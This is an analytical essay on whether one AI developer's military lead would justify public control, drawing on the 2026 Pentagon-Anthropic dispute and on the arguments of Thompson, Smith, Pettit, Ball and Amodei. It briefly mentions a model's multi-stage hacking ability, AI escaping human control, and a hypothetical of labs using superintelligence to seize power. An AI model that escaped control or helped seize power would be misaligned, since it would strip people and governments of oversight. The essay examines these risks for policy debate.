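# When One AI Developer's Military Lead Would Justify Public Control

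## What the question asks and what it assumes

Private companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems. Governments, the companies and outside scholars disagree about whether the companies should keep owning such systems however powerful they become. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put the question in its broadest form over the weekend of 28 February 2026, while answering questions on X about a contract OpenAI had just signed with the Pentagon. He asked whether "a democratically elected government or unelected private companies" should have more say over advanced AI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026), he admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed".

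Altman's own answer leaned towards government. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduced an exchange in which he said unelected company leaders should not have as much power as an elected government. He had a contract to defend, so his answer deserves somewhat less weight. But he was uneasy about the government too. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) quoted him calling the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, a rival developer that had refused some military uses of its models, "an extremely scary precedent".

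David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute quoted Altman's question in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*. He argued that competition between firms and light regulation are enough for most products, but may not be for AI. AI is good at writing code, he said, including the code that goes into better AI, so a small advantage could multiply and one company might "streak ahead and grab an insurmountable lead". He added that a company exists to sell products and reward investors, while a democratic state answers to all its people. He stopped short of recommending state ownership and looked instead to new kinds of partnership.

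Wroe's fear raises the question of how far ahead one developer would have to be in hacking, autonomous forces (drones and other weapons that operate without a human at the controls) and other military-relevant abilities before private ownership became unacceptable. Here, a lead is insurmountable if no rival, including the state, could close it before the leader could use it. The lead's length in months is a poor guide on its own. A twelve-month lead leaves rivals time to catch up if the firm needs two years to turn better AI into usable power, but a three-month lead may be enough if it needs only two months.

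Wroe thought that even an oligopoly, a market with a few dominant sellers, would concentrate too much power. If he is right, a threshold that measured only one firm's lead over the next would miss three evenly matched companies that had all become more powerful than the state.

### Frontier developers and what they keep inside

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the most capable level in existence. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. He notes that public money paid for the discoveries behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. Most AI funding is private. US private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal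 government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

In *AI and International Security*, four OpenAI staff members (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) say it is plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research and development budget of nearly every country. They concede that the comparison is rough, because public figures rarely separate the cost of developing AI from the cost of running it for customers. The United States may be an exception, with about $140 billion for military research, development and testing in 2025. Even so, private spending is so large that a company, rather than a government laboratory, will probably be the first to have the next major advance.

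These firms do not always offer the public their best models. An internal model is one that a developer uses itself but has not released. A company may hold a model back because testing takes time, because the model is useful for its own work, or because it is dangerous to sell. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, came close to being a purely internal model. Anthropic reported that its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, while only certain customers had access. These were mainly members of Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic (2026) set up with Apple, Google, Microsoft and others so that they could secure critical software. The company later replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access for which security teams can apply. For some months before that, a small group had exclusive access, meaning that they could use a tool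 nobody else could. An outsider who compares released products may therefore be measuring an earlier lead rather than the current one.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking, and where that skill came from matters for the threshold for public control. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company did not train the model on security tasks. The skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, which any developer pursues for ordinary commercial reasons. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely finish beginners' exercises. The institute's controlled tests don't show what the model would do unprompted, because the institute told it to attack and gave it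 network access.

General ability counts as militarily relevant even when nobody intends it for military use. Pruet and colleagues observe that frontier models tend to improve in mathematics, coding and writing at about the same time. If that pattern holds, the group that reaches one important threshold first will reach many of them first. They cite the marine chronometer as an earlier example of unintended military use. Its makers designed it for commercial navigation, but it also let navies determine their longitude, and nations that had been safe from European fleets soon became vulnerable to them. Pruet and colleagues also allow for "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. A developer could be far ahead in hacking but have no particular lead in drones, which also require factories.

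### How much power is too much

The usual term for the extreme case is "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, 2017). Katja Grace sets out the conditions in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for a reading group. One project's capability must exceed that of the others by a big enough gap, and the faster AI improves, the wider the gap a given head start produces. A project that begins only slightly later could therefore still be far less capable when the leader arrives.

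That is a very high bar. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's post, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the discussion below the post, he added that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

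But a firm that wanted to defy its own government would only have to overcome that state's capacity to enforce its orders for as long as the contest lasted, not outcompete the world. It would start from inside the country, perhaps with its software already running in ministries and on military networks. Many useful threats involve no conquest. Segal suggests that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments in an essay excerpted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), and warned that they could use their products to "brainwash" an enormous user base. Neither scenario requires a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

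It helps, then, to separate three levels of private power. The labels are not standard ones.

*Dependence* means the state cannot do without the firm. *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* (Fattahi, 2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier AI on the US military's classified networks. A firm can reach this level with a modest lead over its rivals, or with no lead in ability if it was merely the first to get security approval.

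*Resistance* means that the state cannot compel the firm. Anthropic's refusal to accept contract language allowing "all lawful purposes" is a weak example, because any business may decline a contract and because the Pentagon could and did retaliate. *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) reports that the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 4 March that the company was a supply chain risk to national security. A full example would be a firm that ignored a statute or a court order without consequence.

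*Superiority* means that the firm could defeat the state. The only case of this is hypothetical. Segal imagines laboratories that achieve superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field) and then use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

The levels call for different responses. A government can end its dependence on a company by finding a second supplier, so dependence is a procurement problem and hardly a reason for a takeover. A state can't take over a firm that could defeat it, so a rule that waited for superiority would take effect too late. A sensible threshold, if there is one, must therefore be below superiority, and whoever sets it will be acting on a forecast.

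All this assumes that the firm is a single actor whose leaders decide what its AI does. Grace's summary gives two reasons to be careful with that assumption. The group that builds a system may be much larger than the group that controls it, so "the company" could mean thousands of employees or a handful of executives. And an AI could be more capable than everyone else combined without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if many parties each controlled their own copies. A developer that sells its best model to anyone has less power over others than one that keeps it. It is also possible that nobody at the firm controls the system, which would be a problem under either public or private ownership.

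### Control, ownership and the person at the top

Public control means that public institutions have binding authority over how a developer builds a system and how people use it. Nationalisation, the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, is one way to get it. But control and ownership can exist separately. A regulator can have the power to forbid a release without owning any shares, and a government can own shares that entitle it to profits but not votes.

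Bostrom expected that once intelligence agencies took superintelligence seriously, any project showing sufficient progress could be "promptly nationalized". Carrigan (2023) quotes this passage in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* and finds it politically naive, partly because it assumed that technology firms were not already closely tied to the national security establishment. Altman had a similar outcome in mind when he wrote that building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, might be better as a government project.

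In 2026 the government has mostly sought to influence AI companies without taking ownership of them. Fortune wrote that the quarrel over Anthropic raised the prospect that the government might nationalise an AI laboratory or coerce one into delivering technology on its preferred terms. Later in the year, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos Preview from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, but it did not take ownership of the company. Whether the objection amounted to public control depends on whether Anthropic was legally free to ignore it. Pressure that works only because a firm fears retaliation is influence, which falls short of binding authority and is less accountable.

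It also matters who within a government would be in charge. When Altman said that government is "supposed to be more powerful than private companies", a journalist asked the obvious question in the title of a Gizmodo article, *Sam Altman Says 'Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.' Which Government?* A president who could direct the most capable system in existence by personal order, with no legislature, court or inspector able to stop him, would have personal control of it, even if it were called public property. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* addresses a milder version of the danger. It proposes that Congress designate certain high-risk areas in which the executive branch would need congressional approval to deploy AI, because relying on the executive's good faith would be unwise. Anyone who favours taking a dangerous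 system away from a company's executives has to say who would control it instead, and how many people would share that control.

### Where things stand, and what divides people

As of December 2026, several developers are close together, and no public evidence shows that any of them holds an insurmountable lead. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies reached this similar and militarily interesting result at roughly the same time, but they are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders cannot work out a lead in months. They also said that they had promptly told the US government, but their cooperation leaves open what the government would have known if they had kept quiet.

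People who accept all of these facts still hold three different views. Some think public institutions must take control past a certain point. Thayer (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, starts with the military question and argues that no company should be able to dictate the terms of war. He assigns that job to the federal government, "including Congress". Others would leave ownership private and rely on law. Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) defends light regulation on the grounds that the United States has stayed ahead of China without a major catastrophe. It adds that a statute passed in 2024 would already be badly out of date, because few outsiders worried about AI agents then. That record is real, but it comes from a period in which no firm had come near the threshold at issue. A third group distrusts any single holder, whether a company or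 a state, and wants the strongest AI capabilities spread among several.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for a takeover weakens if rivals reliably catch up within months, or if a lead in software cannot become military force without soldiers and factories. If outsiders cannot measure a lead, a legal threshold may never be triggered, or a rumour may trigger it. People also interpret past government takeovers of dangerous private power differently. Someone who agrees that a firm has become too powerful may still oppose public control because they think the government would be more dangerous with that power, or doubt that any available form of control would work.

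## The case for public control

During the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, several writers argued that no state could let a private company keep power that rivalled its own. The most influential was Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery. His article *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in early March 2026, began with the American strikes on Iran that weekend. He wrote that it was pointless to argue about whether the strikes broke international law, because no body could enforce that law against the United States. In his view, what a state may do depends on what others can stop it from doing.

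Thompson then applied this reasoning to AI companies. He argued that some capabilities are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do. It could bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. AI may become such a capability, a premise Thompson took from Amodei, who had said in January that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson concluded that a company that builds such AI, and insists on the last word over its use, is building a power base that may come to rival the US military. He thought that either Anthropic would accept a subordinate position and leave these decisions to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

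Ben Thompson argued that laws and property rights hold because somebody can enforce them, so governments will treat AI as a source of power if it becomes one. His argument would hold for any government with an army, democratic or not. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, had asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Thompson agreed with Luckey but called his own argument "much more basic and brutal". According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), a summary of an interview on 2 March, he meant it as a description of how governments behave and did not endorse the Pentagon's conduct.

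Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has called for more public oversight of AI for years, thought Thompson might well be right to predict that governments will move against any company that looks like a rival. But he objected that Thompson went from describing what powerful people do to telling everyone else to accept it. He has a point, since Thompson's closing warning that trust in an unelected executive leads towards despotism goes beyond description. The prediction still matters without the advice, because if it is right, a country can only choose between writing the rules beforehand and improvising them in a crisis. Wiblin also observed that a government afraid of a rival would act on the whole industry and ask Congress for new laws, whereas the Pentagon punished one company and signed a contract with another. That is good evidence about the Pentagon's motives, but it doesn't show that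 Thompson is wrong about AI.

The weakest step in Thompson's argument is the inference that a supplier becomes a rival power by refusing the state. Anthropic had declined two uses of its product, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Thompson conceded that current models were "obviously not yet so powerful that they rival the U.S. military". A refusal gives a company power over the state only if the state cannot get the same thing elsewhere. In this case it could, because OpenAI announced its own agreement almost at once, and Thompson allowed that switching suppliers might be the right outcome. If Anthropic had been two years ahead of everyone else, the same refusal would have left the military with nothing comparable. Thompson presented the dispute as a contest between one company and the state, but its outcome depends partly on how far behind the other companies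 are.

### The monopoly on force

Noah Smith, an economics writer and a friend of Amodei, reluctantly concluded that Thompson was right. Dean Ball, a policy writer, had defended Anthropic on private-property grounds. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Smith replied that property was irrelevant because a state cannot exist without a monopoly on the use of force. If a private militia could defeat the state, it could no longer make laws, defend the country or keep people safe.

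He said this is why the American right to bear arms has limits. By his account, a citizen can own a gun, but not a tank with a working main gun, and certainly not a nuclear bomb. One bomb would not defeat the whole US military, but it would give its owner "local superiority", because the military could not stop him from destroying the city of his choice. Many people in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. A company that demands full control over such a system is therefore, in effect, asking to own a weapon at least that powerful.

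The comparison is imperfect because AI, unlike a nuclear bomb, also has everyday commercial uses. Smith noted that a driver can kill a crowd with a car, but the public may own cars because the economy would suffer too much without them. In the interview that TBPN Digest summarised, Thompson pointed out two more differences. Governments can track and intercept fissile material, but not the files that make up a model. And the government paid for the Manhattan Project from the start, whereas AI costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which companies can sustain only by selling to everyone. A state that took over a laboratory and kept its best models to itself would lose those customers and have to fund the work itself.

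Smith's premise goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, whose lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defined a state as a community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory. Others have a right to use force only as far as the state permits, so the definition leaves room for authorised security guards and private arms factories. It implies that an organisation that lost this monopoly would no longer be a state, but not that a state ought to keep it. The reason to keep it comes from Smith's list of what people would lose along with it.

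Weber's account of how modern states arose is more useful to someone who wants public ownership. He argued that some rulers had to share power with followers who owned the means of administration and war, and that the modern state began when a monarch took those means from them. An army that runs on a company's AI, on terms the company sets, looks a little like a lord who depends on armed vassals. But states that finished taking control of their armies long ago still buy weapons from private firms, and they own the weapons without owning the firms. With AI, the equivalent would be a copy of the model on the government's own computers, under a contract that the developer could not suddenly end. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's contract already prevented it from cutting the military off without warning.

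### Why good intentions do not settle it

Smith also wrote that if Anthropic won the race to superintelligence and kept control of the system, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth", whether or not he embraced the title. Smith objected to anyone having that much power, and wasn't predicting that Amodei, whom he likes, would rule badly. The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed this objection most fully.

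Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, starts from Isaiah Berlin's idea that people are free when nobody interferes with their options, which Berlin pictured as open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of the doors at will. Even if the doorkeeper never does, people get through only because he lets them, which Pettit calls domination. His oldest example is the Roman slave with a kindly master, but he also mentions an employer, "perhaps a corporate body", that can legally fire anyone at will. Even if the employer is benevolent and wishes it did not have this power, its staff still depend on its goodwill.

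A developer therefore can't answer the charge by pointing to its good record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the aim is not to make the master a better person but "to render him less of a master". A slave who learns to please his master may suffer less, but he is no freer. On one account in the encyclopedia, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it. A company's published policies hardly meet that standard, because the company can rewrite them. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) similarly objects that, at the frontier laboratories, the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and decides alone who may use the system and on what terms. Its remedy, though, is for civil society to build an alternative.

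Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that freedom from domination is an obscure name for security against interference. If they are right, only the probability of misuse matters, and a sufficiently careful owner would be acceptable. Pettit answers that people who are safe because their master is kind still have a master. In practice, the good intentions of an AI company's present owners also may not last, because boards replace chief executives and shareholders sell.

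Pettit gives no figure for how much power is too much, but he does say that domination grows as one party can interfere with another more easily and at less risk. Domination can be brief, like a mugger's over a victim, or rest on a lasting inequality. A three-month lead that rivals will close is more like the mugger's advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, domination can be reduced by curbing the master's power or by making people less dependent on him. Competition can make customers less dependent on a company, because they can leave. So a lead makes domination worse, but evenly matched companies can still dominate people who can't easily switch. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that users already cannot take the history they have built up with one firm's system to a competitor. Competition also may not protect people whom a company could attack, since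 they may not be its customers.

### What would set off a takeover

Thompson and Smith want the companies to submit to the state, while others want the state to own them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Ackerman argued that oligarchs cannot be left holding a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He called it a question of sovereignty and suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

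The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders reached a similar conclusion for nearly opposite reasons. Their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the government should take over the two companies if they fail financially. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also ties nationalisation to a financial collapse, and adds that the public should own AI because people's collective work built it.

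| Advocate | What would trigger action | What should follow | Does one developer have to be ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | AI grows strong enough to limit the state's freedom of action, and its maker claims the last word over its use | The company submits, or the state breaks it | Partly, because the state can replace a company that has close rivals |
| Smith | Frontier AI becomes likely to be a weapon of mass destruction | The company submits, and the state regulates AI as a weapon | No |
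| Ackerman | The companies hold a weapon of mass destruction, which he thinks they already do | Confiscation without compensation | No |
| Schneier and Sanders | OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets | National laboratories and publicly run computing | No |
| Jacobin | Taxpayers bail out the industry | Public ownership | No |

Schneier and Sanders' trigger for nationalisation, a company's failure, is most likely to occur when no company has a lead. They describe the best models as basically commodities, with open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind, which is one reason they doubt that the companies can make a lasting profit. A developer far enough ahead to threaten the state could sell something nobody else had, and would probably have little trouble finding investors. Nationalising a failed company may be good industrial policy, but the proposal doesn't help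 decide how much military power a successful one may hold.

Ackerman's case for public control depends on AI companies actually building a weapon. He opens with a draft bill from Anthropic under which, as he reads it, regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He also cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. But he then says outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. If it is fraud, there is no weapon to confiscate, and if the danger is that AI will escape everyone's control, changing who owns it would not remove that danger.

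Thompson and Smith are concerned with military power directly. Both write of a private rival to the US military, but their examples involve weaker powers. North Korea deters the United States despite being far weaker. In Smith's example, the owner of a single bomb would lose a war but could still destroy a city. Their argument therefore applies once a company reaches resistance, the point at which the state can no longer compel it, even if the company could not defeat the state.

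Smith expects governments to act on a forecast, once they think frontier AI will probably become such a weapon. His argument doesn't require a single company to be ahead. He thinks that if several companies each had superintelligence, their chiefs would be "warlords" and every government would be subordinate to them.

A lead matters more to Thompson, who thinks that when AI has spread widely, the best defence against it will be other AI. He supports open-source models partly for that reason. If one company were far ahead, nobody else would have comparable AI to defend themselves with. He doesn't advocate public control in general, either. Stratechery's *Government Organizations* lists a later piece in which he dismissed Amodei's plan for "pacing the frontier" as unrealistic and mostly geared to "political control of AI".

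### From public authority to public ownership

The state's monopoly on force gives it good grounds to decide who may build and use a weapon, but it can do so by issuing licences. Smith asks for something similar. He worries that the public has AI agents "with no licensing requirements, monitoring, or centralized control", and he imagines an angry teenager using one to obtain a lethal virus. This fear conflicts somewhat with his fear of an emperor, because a developer that shares its best model widely has less power over everyone else but also makes the model available to more people who might misuse it. Thompson wants new laws and more accountable oversight. Pettit's remedies for private domination include criminal law, the right to sue, and protections for workers and consumers, but not public ownership.

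The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. Anyone who uses it to mean public ownership has to show that the law could not control the company. A firm with the best hacking tools might be able to deceive inspectors or defy a court, but it could also resist a takeover, so this danger is a reason to act early, whether by regulation or by purchase. A better argument for ownership is that a regulator may learn of an internal model only when the developer reports it, whereas an owner can appoint the people who run the laboratory. Another, from Schneier and Sanders, is that market incentives corrupt even companies with good founders, as they think has already happened to OpenAI and Anthropic. Public ownership would at least remove one source of those incentives, the shareholders.

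A state that took over an AI laboratory would get the model's files and the computers, but the engineers who knew how to build the next model could resign. Weber thought that a ruler needed the loyalty of his officials as well as the material means of administration, and that he secured this loyalty through pay and honour. Schneier and Sanders would put the engineers' pay on civil service scales and let anyone dissatisfied go elsewhere. If many left, the lead the state had acquired might already be shrinking.

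More seriously, Pettit's argument applies to the government too. He writes that any state able to protect its citizens from domination probably has enough power to dominate them. An unchecked president would be as much a doorkeeper as a company's chief executive. Smith's argument does not rule this out, because he expects any state, "a republic, a democracy, or otherwise", to try to seize control of frontier AI. If that expectation justifies a takeover, it also justifies one by the Chinese Communist Party.

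Some advocates, Luckey most of all, answer that voters can remove a government. Even a reasonable-sounding limit on military AI requires someone to decide what counts as autonomous or defensive, and Luckey wanted that person to be accountable to voters. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, similarly read Thompson's essay as a case against rule by corporations, although he noted that the journalist Nilay Patel had read the same passage as a case for fascism. Wiblin replied to Luckey that people in a democracy may refuse to work on projects they oppose. He cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans favoured companies restricting military use of their AI as favoured letting the military use it however it wants. He is right that a supplier need not accept whatever terms a government offers, but if no rival can replace that supplier, its executives set policy for the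 whole country according to their own consciences.

According to TBPN Digest, Thompson answers the complaint that Congress rarely passes serious technology laws by saying that otherwise a private executive will decide alone. But a president could also decide alone, and Gruber remarked that Congress was absent from the whole dispute. Pettit values elections but thinks people also need courts, entrenched rights, an independent press and specialised public bodies that must account for what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as a body that can have wide discretion without dominating anyone, as long as it is accountable for pursuing publicly known goals. A public owner of frontier AI might work similarly, but the checks on it would have to be in place before it took over, because a government that already controlled the system could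 refuse them.

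## The case for private ownership under law

People who want frontier developers to stay in private hands usually share the worry about an unchecked president, and some start their argument from it. They disagree about regulation. Some oppose government control of AI in principle, while others would let public authorities test the companies' models and block dangerous ones but leave ownership unchanged.

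### Against government control as such

Adam Thierer argues against any government stake in AI companies in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. When he wrote it in June, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and reporters had learned that senior Trump officials were discussing shares or profit-sharing with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and calls equity stakes and profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He rejects both because they assume that AI is too important to leave to competing firms.

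His main argument is that markets are a way of finding out which technical approaches work. Nobody knows this in advance, so many firms try and most fail. A government that part-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop, and politics would shape its choices. He also expects government ownership of an information technology to threaten free speech. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

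Thierer's argument is a good one against taking over an industry of close competitors, but it is much weaker if one developer has an insurmountable lead, because the competition he wants to protect as a way of finding things out would already be over. The argument still matters before that point. If developers expected the state to confiscate any company that got too far ahead, investors would have less reason to pay for getting ahead, and the leader would have a good reason to hide its lead.

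Dean Ball is more worried about arbitrary power than about innovation. He was working in the Trump administration when it expanded Anthropic's military contract in July 2025, but he did not work on the expansion. In *Clawed*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he concedes a good deal to the Pentagon. He distinguishes technical limits, such as a contract stating that a fighter jet is not certified above a certain altitude, from policy limits, such as a contract forbidding the air force to fly above that altitude. Anthropic's two restrictions felt more like policy to him. He thinks the military probably should not agree to such terms, although two administrations had agreed to Anthropic's.

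Ball objects to what the Pentagon did next. It could have cancelled the contract and told its other suppliers not to accept similar terms. Instead Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he would stop every military contractor from having "any commercial relations" with Anthropic. Ball doubted that Hegseth had this power, but the threat, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from cloud computing and chips and forced Nvidia, Google and Amazon to sell their investments in it. Ball compares this to the military asking Google for everyone's search data and threatening to ruin the company if it declined. He argues that a firm doesn't really have private property if it can neither set its terms nor walk away.

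None of this rules out public control by statute. Ball says that the proper way to get a new policy is to pass a law, though he adds that in today's America the idea is "increasingly a joke". He objects to officials being able to punish a firm at will, which applies Pettit's complaint about masters to the state. He also warns against assuming that "democratic" control means government control.

Later events partly support him. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* reports that the formal designation in March was narrower than Hegseth's threat, and that Anthropic told its customers it need not affect the vast majority of them. A timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) records that on 27 August a federal court in California ruled the designation unlawful retaliation. This is how private ownership under law is supposed to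 work, but the ruling took almost six months, and a poorer company might not have lasted that long. It also depended on the government accepting the court's authority, which a company whose lead was large enough to cause concern would have to accept too.

A year earlier, Ball (2025) had made a separate argument against a central AI regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It draws on public choice economics, which studies the incentives of officials and lobbyists. Regulated firms tend to shape the rules that govern them. But AI also threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a single regulator with broad authority would give all of them one place to lobby. They might get it to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work. This is a serious objection to a regulator with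 a general mandate, but it has less force against one that only tests for a few catastrophic dangers, because doctors have little reason to lobby over whether a model can break into a power grid.

### Private owners and binding rules

Dario Amodei proposes a regulator with roughly that narrow mandate. Until recently he had asked mainly for transparency laws, because he thought nobody understood the risks well enough to write good rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking has changed this. He would model the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States and bars unsafe planes from flying, but leaves airlines and manufacturers in private hands.

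A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. It would look at four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If it found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, which partly answers Ball and Thierer. Developers would also have to guard their model files against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

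Regulating AI the way the FAA regulates aviation would not address a military lead. The FAA checks whether an aircraft is safe, not whether the airline has become too powerful. Amodei's four tests similarly measure what a model might do if someone misused it or it escaped control. A model could pass all four and still give its owner an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the state.

The penalty has a similar gap, because it applies to deployment. If a developer kept its best model internal and used it to build the next one, the government would have no release to block, unless the law counted internal use as deployment. The test for automated research comes closest to the problem, since a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull away from its rivals. But that would happen inside the company. Ball's 2025 paper is better on this point because it would regulate the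 company rather than the model, and would cover everything the company develops, "whether for internal or public deployment".

Amodei says his proposal may not be enough for long. The most powerful systems may, "perhaps relatively soon", look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity and not just to public safety. More aggressive regulation might then be necessary. His example is severe biological risks, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far larger than one caused by hacking. He doesn't want to write those stronger rules yet, because rules written too early tend to target the wrong risks.

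He does not say what the stronger measures would be, who would decide when they were needed, or whether private ownership would survive. His condition also depends on how dangerous the technology is, not on how far ahead one company is. Five evenly matched developers could meet it together, while one developer with a long lead might not if its advantage lay in, for example, military planning rather than pathogens.

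Yet Amodei clearly thinks that leads matter between countries. He imagines AI equivalent to 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture and 10 million on weapons research. A nation three years behind, he writes, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. As things stand, a company would own that data centre. If a three-year lead could give one country that much advantage over another, a company three years ahead of its own government would also be alarming, at least once it could get the drones manufactured.

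He comes close to saying so. He cites the East India Company and American firms in the Gilded Age as businesses that captured the state or came to resemble one. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He proposes specific legal limits on governments, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, and a legal panel or court with an "off switch" for such weapons. He proposes the testing regime for companies, along with more internal separation of powers than is usual in business, and gives Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example of such separation.

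### What Amodei wants, and what he stands to gain

Amodei has said repeatedly that he should not be the one to decide. In a television interview in November 2025, he acknowledged that no one had elected him (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). During the Pentagon dispute, he conceded that letting a private company set the limits on military AI was not tenable in the long run, and said that Congress must set them (Fortune, 2026).

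Amodei's remarks on CBS in September 2026 went further. In a clip posted by Rupar (2026), he called it "very strange that this technology is being built by a private company" and said that the government and the public need "a stake". His next sentence was "And that's why we've supported regulation", so he more likely meant a say in how companies build AI than the government share purchases proposed that summer. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, also understood him to be suggesting joint governance and not sole government control. This fits a June interview, reported in TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*, in which he said that he would not have chosen private development, but that the government should not completely take over Anthropic.

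Amodei has a large interest in the answer. Regulated private ownership would leave him in charge of a company that was nearing a valuation of $1 trillion when he published his essay, as The New Republic pointed out. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) complains that he asks for the kind of regulation Anthropic can afford, and implies that smaller rivals can't. Ball is generally sceptical of such claims, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades. Amodei is also asking for a power that the government could use against his products. I would discount his view that ownership should stay private, because it protects his position, and give more weight to his admission that companies need outside control, because that could work against his interests.

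### Whether a company can restrain itself

Anthropic's structure is the best available test of Amodei's idea that a company can have internal checks on its leaders. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists two co-founders in its top posts, Amodei as chief executive and his sister, Daniela Amodei, as president.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of Anthropic's five classes of common stock is for sale, and that it gives buyers almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they should have less reason to put profit first. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on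 nearly everything else shareholders decide. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote.

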